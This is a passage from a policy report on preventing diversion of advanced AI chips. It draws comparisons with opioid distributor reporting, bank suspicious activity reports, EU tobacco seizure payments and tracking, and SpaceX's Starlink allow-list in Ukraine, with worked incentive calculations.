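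The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) describes the design. Each distributor's ordering system automatically sends its data daily or almost daily. On days without sales, it sends a "zero report" so that nobody mistakes a broken connection for a lack of sales. State authorities can examine individual pharmacies. Distributors can see a pharmacy's total purchases but not what any particular rival sold to it, which protects their commercial secrets.

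In a later phase, which the plan tentatively set for November 2025, the clearinghouse might check each order before shipment and instruct the distributor to hold or block it. This would go much further than collecting the distributor's reports, because the company that earns money from the sale would no longer decide whether to ship.

The clearinghouse is only partly independent. Its supervisory panel is made up of representatives of the states and the three distributors, and the distributors invited bids on the panel's behalf. The distributors have a legitimate role in designing the system because they know the data and have to operate under it. But they will also have a say in what counts as a suspicious order, which Masters and the DEA disagreed about.

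There seems to be no published evidence on how well the clearinghouse works. Its first phase was due to start on 1 November 2023. Cencora's *Helping combat the opioid epidemic*, which gives figures for September 2024, describes the company as still working with a vendor to set it up during the 2025 fiscal year. An undated McKesson page also refers to it in the future tense. So the system was apparently not yet running more than two and a half years after the companies committed to the settlement, despite a contractual deadline and rich sponsors. Patient privacy and the number of states involved may explain some of the delay. A clearinghouse for chips would not have to protect patient privacy and would connect only a handful of chipmakers and server makers, but it would have to deal with foreign governments.

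### Banks and suspicious activity reports

Banks have a similar duty under the Bank Secrecy Act. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering (disguising the origin of criminal money) or certain other crimes. It must usually file within 30 days with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

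When a bank reports a suspicious customer, the law prevents the customer from suing the bank over the report and forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. Both rules would suit chipmakers. If chipmakers had been under such a ban in 2025, Nvidia's general counsel would at least have known, when he spoke to Megaspeed's Alice Huang that year, that he could not mention any report Nvidia had made.

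FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4 percent of their reports. Banks have an interest in a low figure because they want to file fewer reports. The figure also leaves out cases where investigators search the reports by name and never contact the bank. Still, it suggests that the great majority of reports lead to no visible action.

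### The "crying wolf" model

Előd Takáts, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, offered an explanation in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). His title refers to the fable of the shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when the wolf does. The logic runs as follows:

1. A bank sees that a transaction looks odd, but it can't be certain that it is money laundering.
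2. The government has too few investigators to examine every transaction, so it depends on banks to point out the worst.
3. If an unreported transaction later turns out to be laundering, the government fines the bank. It can't easily tell how suspicious the transaction looked at the time.
4. The bank pays no fine for reporting a harmless transaction.
5. As fines rise, the bank therefore reports transactions that look less and less suspicious.
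6. The investigators have to pick from a larger pile that contains a smaller share of real cases.

Let p be the chance that a transaction is laundering, F the fine the bank can expect if it is and the bank has not reported it, and c the cost of filing a report. A bank that wants to save money files when

pF > c, or p > c/F

Suppose a report costs $100 and the bank handles 100,000 transactions. Of these, 100 look very suspicious and half of them are laundering. Another 1,000 look slightly odd, and 2 percent are laundering. The remaining 98,900 look ordinary, and about 10 of them are laundering. The investigators have time for 100 cases, which they pick at random from the reports. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model works:

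| Expected fine | Bank reports if the chance of laundering exceeds | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases the investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 70 | About 6 |
| $2 million | 0.005% | 100,000 | 80 | Usually none |

With the smallest fine, the bank leaves 30 laundering cases unreported, but investigators catch far more criminals than with the larger fines. In the last row, the bank reports every transaction, so its reports contain no information. It also no longer has a reason to monitor its customers, since it will file a report whatever it finds.

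A fine can also be too low. At an expected fine of $100, the bank would save money by reporting nothing. Takáts therefore argued for moderate fines, or for charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000, so a bank facing a $10,000 fine would go back to reporting only transactions with more than a 10 percent chance of being laundering.

Takáts cited the United States after the September 2001 attacks as evidence. The government got tougher on banks, and reports rose sharply while money-laundering prosecutions fell. The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one country in an unusual period. Prosecutors had been told to concentrate on terrorism, which could also have reduced laundering cases.

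The assumption that investigators pick reports at random is also too pessimistic. Real reports contain a written account, and an investigator who already has a suspect can search millions of them in seconds. A report that seems unimportant may become valuable years later when its subject turns up in another case. Flooding does the most damage when the authorities use reports to find new suspects, which is mainly what BIS would want chipmakers' reports for.

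Heavy fines have not led every bank to report too much. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said that over six years it had left 92 percent of its transaction volume outside its automatic monitoring. Its managers presumably thought the chance of discovery was small, so the model's F looked small to them too. The authorities could punish TD Bank for failing to monitor because banks have a separate duty to monitor transactions, and a bank can't defend itself by saying it noticed nothing to report.

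### Why distributors said too little and banks say so much

Part of the difference is that reporting burdens distributors more than banks. A distributor that reports an order has to refuse the sale or investigate enough to clear it, and may lose the pharmacy to a competitor. A bank that files a report can usually keep the account and go on earning from it, although banks do close accounts after repeated reports. Distributors therefore have a reason not to report doubtful orders, while banks have a reason to report doubtful transactions just in case.

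Lawmakers can influence whether a chipmaker's position is more like an opioid distributor's or a bank's. If every report automatically stopped sales to the customer, the chipmaker would be in the distributor's position, and its staff might start clearing alerts the way Masters' staff did. It would be in the bank's position if reports had no consequences for the customer and it could be fined only for failing to report. The chipmaker could then protect itself by sending BIS a report on every chip that missed a check, and BIS might get ten extra employees to read them.

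A compromise would be to let sales continue for a short, fixed period after a report while someone investigates. The chipmaker would not lose a customer over a fault as minor as a loose cable, but it would know that an unresolved case would stop the next delivery. BIS could also require each report to explain what went wrong and how the company investigated. The DEA did not ask distributors why they considered an order suspicious until it opened a new online system in 2019, and one of its officials told the inspector general that this information would have helped.

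An outside auditor who samples closed alerts could also sample the chipmaker's reports to catch careless ones. Penalties for careless reports would need to stay much lower than those for hiding a diversion, or staff would go back to not reporting diversions.

### How chips differ from pills and payments

Nobody can trace a pill once someone has swallowed it, so a distributor has to judge an order before shipping it. A chip lasts for years, and the chipmaker can query it again a month later. This makes a mistaken report easier to correct and lets the chipmaker check what a customer has told it.

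Suppose 1,000 chips stop replying, of which 950 have an innocent reason and 50 are in China. Each month, half of the innocent chips that are still silent come back online, while the diverted ones never do. After three months about 119 innocent chips remain, and diverted chips have gone from 5 percent of the silent group to

50 ÷ (119 + 50) ≈ 30 percent

After six months, diverted chips would make up more than three-quarters of the chipmaker's list of suspects. A distributor or bank cannot improve its own list by waiting. But the smuggler's customer could use the chips during those six months, so the chipmaker should still report large or strange gaps at once. The method also fails if the smuggler can make a diverted chip appear to reply from the right place.

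Chip sales also involve far fewer customers. McKesson had to assess 1.6 million orders in one state, but a BIS official could read a report on every large foreign buyer of AI chips and phone the chipmaker with questions. Needless reports are therefore less likely to hide important ones, provided that companies group missing chips by customer.

A company with fewer customers is more tempted to stay silent, though, because it has more to lose by reporting one. No single pharmacy in Colorado can have mattered much to McKesson, the fifth-largest company in the country, and it still reported hardly any. By contrast, Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia's chips in one month. If a distributor would not report small customers when the law clearly required it, there is little reason to expect a chipmaker to report a huge one voluntarily.

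Nvidia has one advantage over the distributors because its chips are scarce, so a customer it refuses has fewer alternatives than a pharmacy did. A distributor that refused a pharmacy lost business and might not even have kept the pills off the street, since the pharmacy could go to another distributor.

BIS, however, has less reach over chip buyers abroad than the DEA has over American pharmacies. The DEA can inspect a pharmacy and take away its registration, while BIS needs a foreign government's cooperation to enter a warehouse in Malaysia. BIS would therefore have more trouble checking a customer's explanation that a chipmaker had accepted too easily.

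## Cigarette tracking by the industry and by independent bodies

Cigarette manufacturers resemble chipmakers more closely than drug distributors or banks do, because they make the product that is diverted and they too keep the money from a sale if the goods later reach an illegal market. The European Union tried to change this by charging manufacturers when customs seized large loads of their cigarettes. It later reduced the industry's control over cigarette tracking.

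### Why manufacturers supplied smugglers in the 1990s

By one estimate, about a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on illegal markets in the 1990s (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018, *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*). There is strong evidence that manufacturers were involved, including court judgments, the companies' admissions and internal documents they had to release in lawsuits.

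Smuggling helped the tobacco companies in several ways. Untaxed cigarettes are cheap, so people smoke more of them. Smugglers could also get a brand into a country that restricted imports, and the companies could blame the smuggling on high taxes. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 review, describes international tobacco companies organising smuggling from the United States into Canada in the mid-1990s, after which Canada cut its tobacco taxes for a time. Between 2008 and 2010, Canada's four major tobacco companies pleaded guilty to smuggling and were fined a total of C$1.7 billion.

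In November 2000 the EU sued Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and Japan Tobacco in New York, and ten member states later joined the suit. The court dismissed the smuggling claims because American courts need not enforce another country's taxes, so it never ruled on the facts. The EU appealed and lost. In July 2004 it settled with Philip Morris International (PMI), which admitted no liability. Similar agreements with Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Imperial Tobacco followed by 2010.

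### A payment for each seized load

PMI agreed to pay about $1 billion over 12 years. These payments did not depend on how much smuggling occurred, so they gave PMI no reason to prevent it. The agreement therefore made PMI pay more when its smuggled cigarettes were seized. It also required PMI to vet its customers, sell no more in each market than local smokers would buy, and put a scannable code on every master case of 10,000 cigarettes.

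The text of the agreement, which the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv publishes, sets out what happened after a seizure:

1. A member state seized at least 50,000 cigarettes carrying a PMI brand and told OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.
2. OLAF notified PMI, which had 30 days to inspect the load and take samples.
3. Within another 30 days, PMI stated whether the cigarettes were genuine or counterfeit.
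4. If they were genuine, PMI paid all the tax that would have been due on them and named the first buyer. If they were counterfeit, it paid nothing but had to document its finding.

PMI owed the money even if it had followed every rule, with a few exceptions such as cigarettes it could show were stolen. If seizures of genuine cigarettes passed a baseline of 90 million in a year, PMI would owe five times the tax on the excess.

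How well this deterred smuggling depended on how often customs caught a load. OLAF estimates that a container of 10 million cigarettes represents €2 million in lost tax. The European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016) puts the seizure payment at several times PMI's profit on the cigarettes. If it was four times, PMI earned €500,000 on the container. With s as the chance of a seizure, supplying smugglers lost money only when

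s × €2 million > €500,000, or s > 25 percent

The real chance was probably much lower. At €0.20 in tax per cigarette, OLAF's estimate of €10 billion in yearly losses implies about 50 billion illegal cigarettes. Authorities in the EU seized 3.8 billion in 2012, or 7.6 percent of that. The expected payment on the container was then

0.076 × €2 million = €152,000

which is less than a third of the profit. At the fivefold rate it would have been €760,000, more than the profit. But PMI never reached the baseline, and the EU later raised it to 450 million cigarettes in exchange for extending the payments to newer member states. These are rough figures, and PMI also had its reputation and future lawsuits to think of. The seizure payments alone were probably too small to make leaks unprofitable.

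### PMI's judgments on its own packs

PMI saved money whenever it declared a seized load counterfeit. Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues (2015) found in *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* that up to October 2013 the four manufacturers had declared 78 percent of the cigarettes seized under their agreements to be counterfeit, about 3.2 billion in all. In 2011 PMI put the figure at 92 percent for its own brands. But a study that PMI commissioned estimated that only 16 percent of the illegal Philip Morris cigarettes smoked in the EU that year were counterfeit.

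Joossens and colleagues acknowledge a possible innocent explanation. Counterfeits may travel in larger loads than genuine cigarettes, so seizures above 50,000 cigarettes would contain more of them. An independent laboratory could have settled the matter. The agreement provided for a binding verdict from one if OLAF disputed PMI's finding, but no such laboratory had tested a seized cigarette by October 2013.

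The European Commission defended the process in 2016. It said customs officers could often recognise counterfeits themselves, and that some countries sent large seizures to their own laboratories. One large member state had checked 124 of the manufacturers' findings and found no errors. If the manufacturers had been wrong 5 percent of the time and that country had picked its cases at random, the chance of finding no errors would have been

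0.95¹²⁴ ≈ 0.002

This is good evidence that false findings were not widespread, though the Commission did not say how the country chose its cases. The Commission also said that member states had occasionally used an independent laboratory in Scotland. Those tests may have come after October 2013, which would reconcile the two accounts.

The Commission's other argument is weaker because the payments add up across seizures. The Commission said that a single seizure often cost a manufacturer only a few thousand euros, too little to justify lying for a company with yearly revenue of almost $30 billion. But if a tenth of the 3.2 billion cigarettes had been genuine, the false findings would have saved the manufacturers about €64 million, compared with the roughly €71 million they paid in total for seizures up to 2012.

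### What happened to smuggling

Member states seized 116 million genuine PMI cigarettes in 2006 and 19 million in 2014, a fall of 84 percent. The fall was similar when the Commission included counterfeits of PMI brands, so it wasn't just a result of PMI labelling more of the seized cigarettes as counterfeit. Total cigarette seizures fell by only 30 percent. PMI also gave investigators information that led to arrests and helped them close illegal factories.

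The Commission said the agreement had made an important contribution but accepted that it could not prove cause and effect. Smugglers had moved to smaller loads, many of which fell below the threshold of 50,000 cigarettes. In Poland, the average seizure in 2011 was about 5,200. According to the agreement, bulk smuggling of PMI's cigarettes had already fallen greatly by 2004. PMI had an interest in that wording, but if it is accurate, the lawsuits and bad publicity may have caused much of the decline before PMI owed anything for seizures.

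The illegal market did not shrink overall. Smugglers replaced PMI's brands with others, especially "cheap whites", cigarettes that little-known factories make legally in one country for illegal sale in another. Joossens and colleagues calculated that seizure payments compensated governments for only 0.08 percent of their estimated tax losses. That figure is a poor measure of how well the payments deterred smuggling, because the losses include those from counterfeits and from cigarettes made by companies outside the agreements.

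The EU also did little to check on PMI. OLAF had two full-time employees to manage all four agreements, while PMI's factories and distribution channels covered more than 100 countries. To force an audit, the Commission first had to prove to an arbitrator that PMI had materially broken the rules, which is hard to do without an audit.

The Commission let the PMI agreement lapse in July 2016 and announced its decision four days before the deadline, according to Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016). The agreements with BAT and Imperial run until 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) found that nobody had assessed their effect and that OLAF had never issued a notice of non-compliance under them. The lack of notices could mean the companies complied or that OLAF rarely checked. In 2014 British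 tax authorities fined BAT £650,000 for oversupplying Belgium, and the fine was later reduced to £10,000.

### Codentify, the industry's own system

In October 2004, three months after settling with the EU, PMI filed its first patent for a system called Codentify. Equipment on the production line prints two codes on each pack. One records details such as the line and time of production. The other is a string of 12 letters and digits that the system derives from the first code using an encrypted digital signature, so that an inspector can check whether the pack is genuine.

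The code is printed on the pack without a hologram or other security feature, so a counterfeiter could copy a valid code from a real pack. The system also depends on the manufacturer to print and record a code for every pack, so a manufacturer that wanted to hide production could leave some packs out. Gilmore and colleagues mention press reports of charges in Argentina alleging that PMI had used Codentify to hide how many cigarettes it made.

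In 2010 PMI licensed Codentify free of charge to its three main competitors, and together they promoted it to governments. Under the EU agreement, each manufacturer kept its own tracking records and gave OLAF the details of a shipment after a seizure. For Codentify, the companies promised "full Government control" through an independent operator, but according to leaked documents, they had already chosen firms to act as that operator. One was FractureCode, a Danish company that bid for a tracking contract in Kenya in 2012. BAT bought the tender papers for FractureCode and apparently drafted its letter of protest.

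Kenya chose a rival system from SICPA, a maker of secure tax stamps. According to government figures, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49 percent and tobacco tax revenue by 20 percent from 2013 to 2015. Better tracking may explain much of these increases, but changes in taxes or policing could also have contributed.

Gilmore and colleagues judged Codentify unfit mainly because the manufacturers who controlled it had an interest in hiding leaks. They also argued that it hadn't worked. The industry said more than 100 countries used it, yet the big companies' genuine cigarettes still made up roughly 60 to 70 percent of the illegal market. They concluded that either the technology was inadequate or the industry's control made it useless.

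The second argument is less convincing than the first. A smuggler can buy genuine packs lawfully in a low-tax country and drive them across a border, and a code alone won't stop that. In the EU, genuine big-company brands fell from 89 percent of the illegal market in 2007 to 58 percent in 2016, according to industry-funded studies. But none of this is a reason for governments to let manufacturers run the tracking.

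The industry argued that Codentify had become independent. In June 2016 its owners sold it to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. PMI said the system now complied with the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and Inexto's managing director later suggested that Inexto had rebuilt it from scratch. But he had spent 14 years at PMI, and two other senior people at Inexto had also worked on Codentify there. PMI companies still held some of the trademarks in 2017, though in 2018 PMI said it had assigned them all to Inexto. Employing former PMI staff does not prove that PMI kept control, since any buyer would want the engineers who understood the system. But a government would still have trouble establishing that such a company was independent.

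### The WHO protocol's ban on delegation

Countries adopted a stricter rule in November 2012 in the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which supplements the WHO treaty and took effect in September 2018. Article 8 requires each member country to have a tracking system with a unique, secure marking on every pack, so that officials can find out where a smuggled pack left the legal supply chain.

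Under Article 8, these duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". Officials who run the tracking may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary. TobaccoTactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* explains that the ban rests on an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. A government can still hire a private company outside the industry, because the protocol defines tracking as the work of authorities "or any person acting on their behalf", as Génération Sans Tabac's *Status of the tobacco product tracking and tracing system* notes.

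### The EU tracking system since 2019

The EU's own system, which began in May 2019, tracks individual packs. Borkowski and Fibbi (2024) explain in *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* that companies must record each pack in near real time as it moves from the factory to the last distributor before a shop. The system also records which shop receives the pack, but not the sale to the smoker.

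An outside company stores the data, so authorities can look up a pack's history without asking the manufacturer. This is a large improvement on the PMI agreement. But the manufacturer selects the storage company and proposes the auditor who checks it, subject to the Commission's approval. Joossens and Roman (2026), in *A wake-up call for the EU*, want the EU to take both choices away from manufacturers and publish the audit reports. They write for the Smoke Free Partnership, which campaigns against tobacco. ITSA, in its *FCTC Protocol Blueprint*, also objects to the EU model's contact with the industry, but ITSA represents makers of tax stamps, who sell a competing product.

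Nobody has shown how well the system works. By late 2026 it had marked well over 200 billion packages, but Joossens and Roman could find no comprehensive public assessment of its effect on smuggling. The European Court of Auditors reported in September 2026 that the EU had no reliable estimate of the illegal market's size. The Commission cites tax losses of €13 billion a year, a figure the auditors advise treating with caution. Only four member states told the auditors they had official data for such estimates, and others relied on industry-funded studies, so the industry still supplies much of the evidence on whether the controls are working.

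The industry also still helps identify seized packs. The Commission's new testing laboratory could replace the manufacturers' judgment, but only 16 member states used it during the audit period, partly because it can handle few samples and takes time to return results. About half of the member states have voluntary cooperation agreements with manufacturers, most of them unpublished. Even the customs authorities in the four countries the auditors visited didn't know what the agreements contained, but they said manufacturers' expertise was useful for judging whether cigarettes were genuine.

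Criminals have set up illegal factories in almost every EU member state. Their packs never enter the legal supply chain, so nobody records them. In 2017, some German and Austrian industry groups argued that tracking would show only the legal trade. Borkowski and Fibbi, who work for the Commission, replied that legal sales can reveal illegal ones. Their method uses each shop's past deliveries, the season and nearby competition to predict how many cigarettes it should receive. If deliveries fall below the prediction across a whole neighbourhood, and not just at one shop that may have closed for a week, someone may be selling illegal cigarettes there.

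They tested this on an invented market in which 10 percent of the traders were illegal sellers. About 94 percent of the alerts had at least one illegal seller nearby, but the method missed many others. It remains unproven on real data, which they could not use because it was confidential. It would also work badly for chips, because a few large customers buy them in irregular batches, so an unusually quiet quarter would be weak evidence of diversion.

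### Paying for each diverted chip

PMI owed seizure payments whether or not it knew where its cigarettes were going. A similar charge on diverted chips would remove much of the advantage of not looking that chipmakers have under US penalties that depend on knowledge. Suppose a chipmaker had to pay $180,000, about four times the price of a GB300, for each of its chips that the authorities found in China. Suppose also that they found a quarter of such chips, and that a customer buying 1,000 had a 10 percent chance of diverting them all. The chipmaker's expected cost would be

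0.10 × 0.25 × 1,000 × $180,000 = $4.5 million

It would save money by spending $100,000 on inspections if these cut the risk by even a few percentage points.

The expected payment would also have to exceed the profit on the sale. With a 70 percent margin, a chipmaker earns $31,500 on a $45,000 chip. A 25 percent chance of paying $180,000 for a diverted chip gives an expected payment of $45,000, so selling to smugglers would lose money. If the charge were only the price of the chip, the expected payment would be $11,250, which is less than the profit, and the charge would fail for the same reason that PMI's probably did.

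However, such a payment would give the chipmaker a new reason to hide diversion. If its own tracking showed a chip in Shenzhen, reporting this to BIS would cost the company $180,000. PMI didn't face this choice in the same way, because customs officers found the cigarettes. A lower rate for chips that the maker reported first would help. The rate could not be zero, or a chipmaker could sell to a smuggler, report the diversion and keep the profit. At a rate of $31,500, the chipmaker would lose its profit by reporting, but staying silent would cost it more on average.

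The chipmaker also must not decide which diverted chips count. It could hardly claim that an advanced AI chip was counterfeit, since almost nobody else can make one and newer Nvidia chips can be identified by a signature. But it could still argue that a chip was stolen, that a photograph of it was fake, or that it had never left Malaysia. Someone outside the company would have to judge those claims, using sales records the company handed over at the time of the sale. The Commission found that nobody could trace seized cigarettes through the supply chain without the manufacturer's help, which gave the manufacturer influence over the result.

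Diverted chips would be harder to find than smuggled cigarettes. European customs officers seize cigarettes on their own territory, but BIS agents can't search a data centre in Shenzhen. They would have to rely on seizures in transit, informants and location signals. If the chipmaker controlled the signals and had to pay for each diverted chip, it would be tempted to collect fewer signals. This kind of charge therefore needs a source of evidence that the company can't switch off.

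In other respects chips are easier to control. A pack of cigarettes carries about €4 in tax, which is too little to justify investigating one missing pack, but even a few missing GB300s justify a visit. Smugglers who lost access to PMI's cigarettes could turn to cheap whites or to illegal factories, some of which recover their set-up costs within weeks, whereas nobody can set up an advanced chip factory in a rented warehouse. Chip smugglers could still switch from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, so the charge would have to apply to every company that designs advanced AI chips.

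## Starlink terminals and machine tools that reveal where they are

Cigarette makers and the EU depended on customs officers to find diverted packs. Terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American rocket company SpaceX, are easier to trace because they have to contact SpaceX's network to work. Even so, Russian soldiers used smuggled terminals in occupied Ukraine for about two years before SpaceX blocked most of them. Some manufacturers build machine tools that stop working if they are moved.

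### How SpaceX knows where a terminal is

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that exchanges signals with low-orbit satellites, each of which crosses the sky within minutes. The network needs the dish's approximate location to pick a satellite overhead and aim a radio beam at the right patch of ground.

SpaceX also uses location to decide who gets service. Starlink does not work in Russia but covers Ukraine within its recognised borders, including the parts Russia occupies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026). When Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, their terminals stopped working at the border, according to DroneXL's (2026) summary of an article in The Atlantic. Because SpaceX has this location data, it could not honestly claim ignorance of where its terminals are, as a chipmaker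 that has never built tracking could about its chips, although it could still avoid studying the data.

SpaceX charges a subscription, so a diverted terminal keeps earning money for as long as somebody pays the bill. The sums were probably small. In early 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence chief put the number of terminals in Russian hands in the thousands, according to the Kyiv Independent. Suppose there were 5,000, each bringing in $100 a month:

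5,000 × $100 × 12 = $6 million a year

Poland alone was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, according to a post by its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, quoted in Ukrinform's *Sikorski responds to Musk's hints about disabling Starlink for Ukraine's Army*. SpaceX therefore had little to gain from Russian subscriptions. If its incentive to act was weak, the more likely reason is that it lost very little by doing nothing.

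### Russian use and SpaceX's replies in 2024

*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces were using Starlink for communications at fixed positions by the end of 2023. On 8 February 2024, after reports on social media, SpaceX said that it did no business of any kind with Russia's government or military (Janes). Three days later, Ukrainian military intelligence released intercepted conversations between Russian soldiers about their terminals. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that to the best of the company's knowledge nobody had sold Starlinks "directly or indirectly to Russia".

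These statements were mostly about sales, although SpaceX was better placed to say where its terminals were working. A Russian unit could be using a terminal that a shop in Poland had sold lawfully. Paton Walsh, Marquardt and colleagues noted in *Ukraine relies on Starlink for its drone war* that the company was unclear about whether the service might work in occupied Ukraine. Musk later told The Economist that Russians had obtained terminals ordered through Ukraine and smuggled east, according to prm.ua's *Elon Musk revealed the scheme for supplying Starlink terminals* (2026). That sounds like an indirect sale, though he may not have known about it in 2024.

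SpaceX also promised to investigate any claim that a barred user had a terminal, and to deactivate the terminal "if confirmed". The policy relied on other people to notice the problem first. Two senior House Democrats, Raskin and Garcia (2024), wrote to the company on 6 March to ask how many such complaints it had received and how many it had investigated. Nobody seems to have published the answers.

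The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 on a black market in Starlink terminals that extended well beyond Ukraine. According to Senator Warren's summary of the findings in a letter to the Pentagon, one online shop promised "tested performance" in occupied Ukrainian territory, and a Sudanese paramilitary group that the US accuses of war crimes had bought hundreds of terminals from dealers in the United Arab Emirates. The group used Starlink's roaming option, which lets customers connect outside the country where they registered. Under pressure from African governments, SpaceX told roaming users that they would lose service if they stayed outside that country for more than two months. Warren objected that this in effect let unlicensed users connect for two months.

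The Pentagon was paying SpaceX $23 million to serve Ukraine, but doubted it could give the company orders. When John Plumb, its head of space policy, was asked in April 2024 about requiring a list of approved terminals, he questioned whether the department was "in a position to make them do these things" (Defense One (2024), *Pentagon can't force Starlink to block service to Russians, US official says*). A month later he said the US, working with Ukraine and SpaceX, had "successfully countered" Russian use (Pavliuk and Oliynyk (2024), *Pentagon blocks access to Starlink for Russians in Ukraine*).

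If the countermeasures worked as Plumb claimed, the success did not last. Reports of Starlink terminals on Russian long-range attack drones began in late 2024, according to Supercluster, and Khimich describes Russian battlefield use as widespread by 2025. Plumb had said that the details of the countermeasures were classified, so outsiders could not check his claim when he made it.

### The list of approved terminals

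*Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (Shuster, 2026) reports that in late January 2026 a Russian drone using Starlink flew through Kyiv's government district so low that officials on the seventh floor saw it pass beneath their windows. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, took evidence of such flights to Musk and asked him to limit Starlink service in Ukraine to approved users. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, also publicly urged Musk to cut off the Russian military.

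SpaceX acted within days. It first disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 90 km/h (RBC-Ukraine), which made the service much less useful on drones. It then built the software for an approved list in a single day, by Shuster's account. The list works as follows:

1. The owner gives the Ukrainian authorities the terminal's identification numbers and, if available, the number of the Starlink account.
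2. Ukraine's defence ministry verifies the details and adds the terminal to the list.
3. SpaceX receives the list and refuses service to every other terminal in Ukraine.

Soldiers register through their units, and businesses through a government website. Civilians have to visit a service centre with an identity document and a taxpayer number, and anyone with several terminals must bring them all, according to *Countering russian drones* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The first batch covered terminals submitted by the end of 3 February, and SpaceX began blocking the rest on 5 February. Later applicants had to wait up to 48 hours.

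A list can separate two armies that a map cannot. Suppose that 1,000 terminals are working along a stretch of the front, 700 of them Ukrainian and 300 Russian, all within a few kilometres of one another. If SpaceX switched off the whole strip, it would silence 700 Ukrainian terminals to stop 300 Russian ones. With a list that contained 98 percent of the Ukrainian terminals and no Russian ones, it would cut off all 300 Russian terminals and only

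700 × 0.02 = 14 Ukrainian terminals

The real list seems to have done roughly this at first. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reports that three Ukrainian commanders intercepted Russian messages about terminals failing in large numbers. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, cites an adviser to the defence minister as saying that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time. Musk has acknowledged that some civilians lost their connection.

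The list clearly disrupted Russian communications and probably helped Ukraine's counterattacks, but nobody can say how much ground Ukraine would have taken without it. Ukraine's top general said his forces had recovered more than 400 square kilometres in about a month, and DroneXL closely linked these gains to the cut-off. But OSW notes that some Ukrainian sources disputed the early advances, and that by 9 February the Russians were bringing terminals for their own satellites to the front in large numbers. One Ukrainian drone operator expected the cut-off to "only buy us a few weeks".

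### Russian terminals registered under Ukrainian names

After SpaceX stopped serving unlisted terminals, Russian agents began trying to get theirs listed. In July 2026, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, detained a man in Dnipro who had allegedly got more than 1,000 terminals verified for Russian forces. He allegedly did this at post offices, using the personal details of people who posed as the buyers. In another case, two men allegedly used forged passports to help register 76 terminals (Euromaidan Press, 2026). In August, the SSU detained another man accused of registering 27 more, according to the Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026).

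If the allegation is true, one man restored service to a thousand terminals. That is a large number, equal to about two-fifths of the 2,420 terminals that Ukrainian hackers had located in one week in February through a fake registration service for Russian soldiers.

The SSU blocked the terminals registered by the man in Dnipro, but it hasn't said how long they had been working. It credits its own officers and doesn't mention any help from SpaceX. SpaceX's data could have helped, because a terminal registered to a civilian in Dnipro but used every day behind Russian lines is worth investigating. SpaceX can see where the terminal is, and the Ukrainian authorities know who registered it, so they would have to combine their records to notice the mismatch.

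Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX also left it exposed to pressure from Washington. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones carrying Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection above 160 km/h. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, before rising again. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) cites Western press sources who say the Trump administration, then in a dispute with Ukraine's president, was behind the limits. If they are right, the US government pressured Ukraine with a control that was meant to protect it and had helped keep Russian drones off the network.

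### Weak incentive or real difficulty

SpaceX may have been slow because it had little reason to hurry, or because it could not tell Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones. Telling them apart was difficult. Oleg Kutkov, an internet analyst in Kyiv, told Paton Walsh and colleagues that two terminals in one place might both come from Poland, with Russians using one and Ukrainians the other. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas suggested that SpaceX might fear misjudging where the front line was and leaving Ukrainians without coverage (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russia reportedly using Starlink in Ukraine* (2024)). Ukraine had also asked SpaceX to keep the service on in parts of the occupied territory.

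But Ukrainian officials were already pressing for a list of approved terminals in March 2024, almost two years before SpaceX enforced one. The list was meant to solve this problem, and the software took a day, so SpaceX can't easily blame the delay on engineering. Some of the delay may have been Ukraine's fault, since a list is useless until owners register, and Warren noted in 2024 that it was unclear when Ukraine's registration rules would take effect or how anyone would enforce them. RBC-Ukraine reported that sources described the eventual cut-off as a political decision by Musk, but his reasons remain unclear.

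Myanmar offers a comparison in which SpaceX did not have to tell Russian users from Ukrainian ones across a front line. Criminal gangs there run large compounds where workers defraud people abroad over the internet. In October 2025 the news agency AFP reported that the compounds had installed large numbers of Starlink receivers, according to The Edition's *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. Myanmar's army then said it had raided one compound and seized 30 terminals, and a committee of the US Congress began investigating Starlink's role that month.

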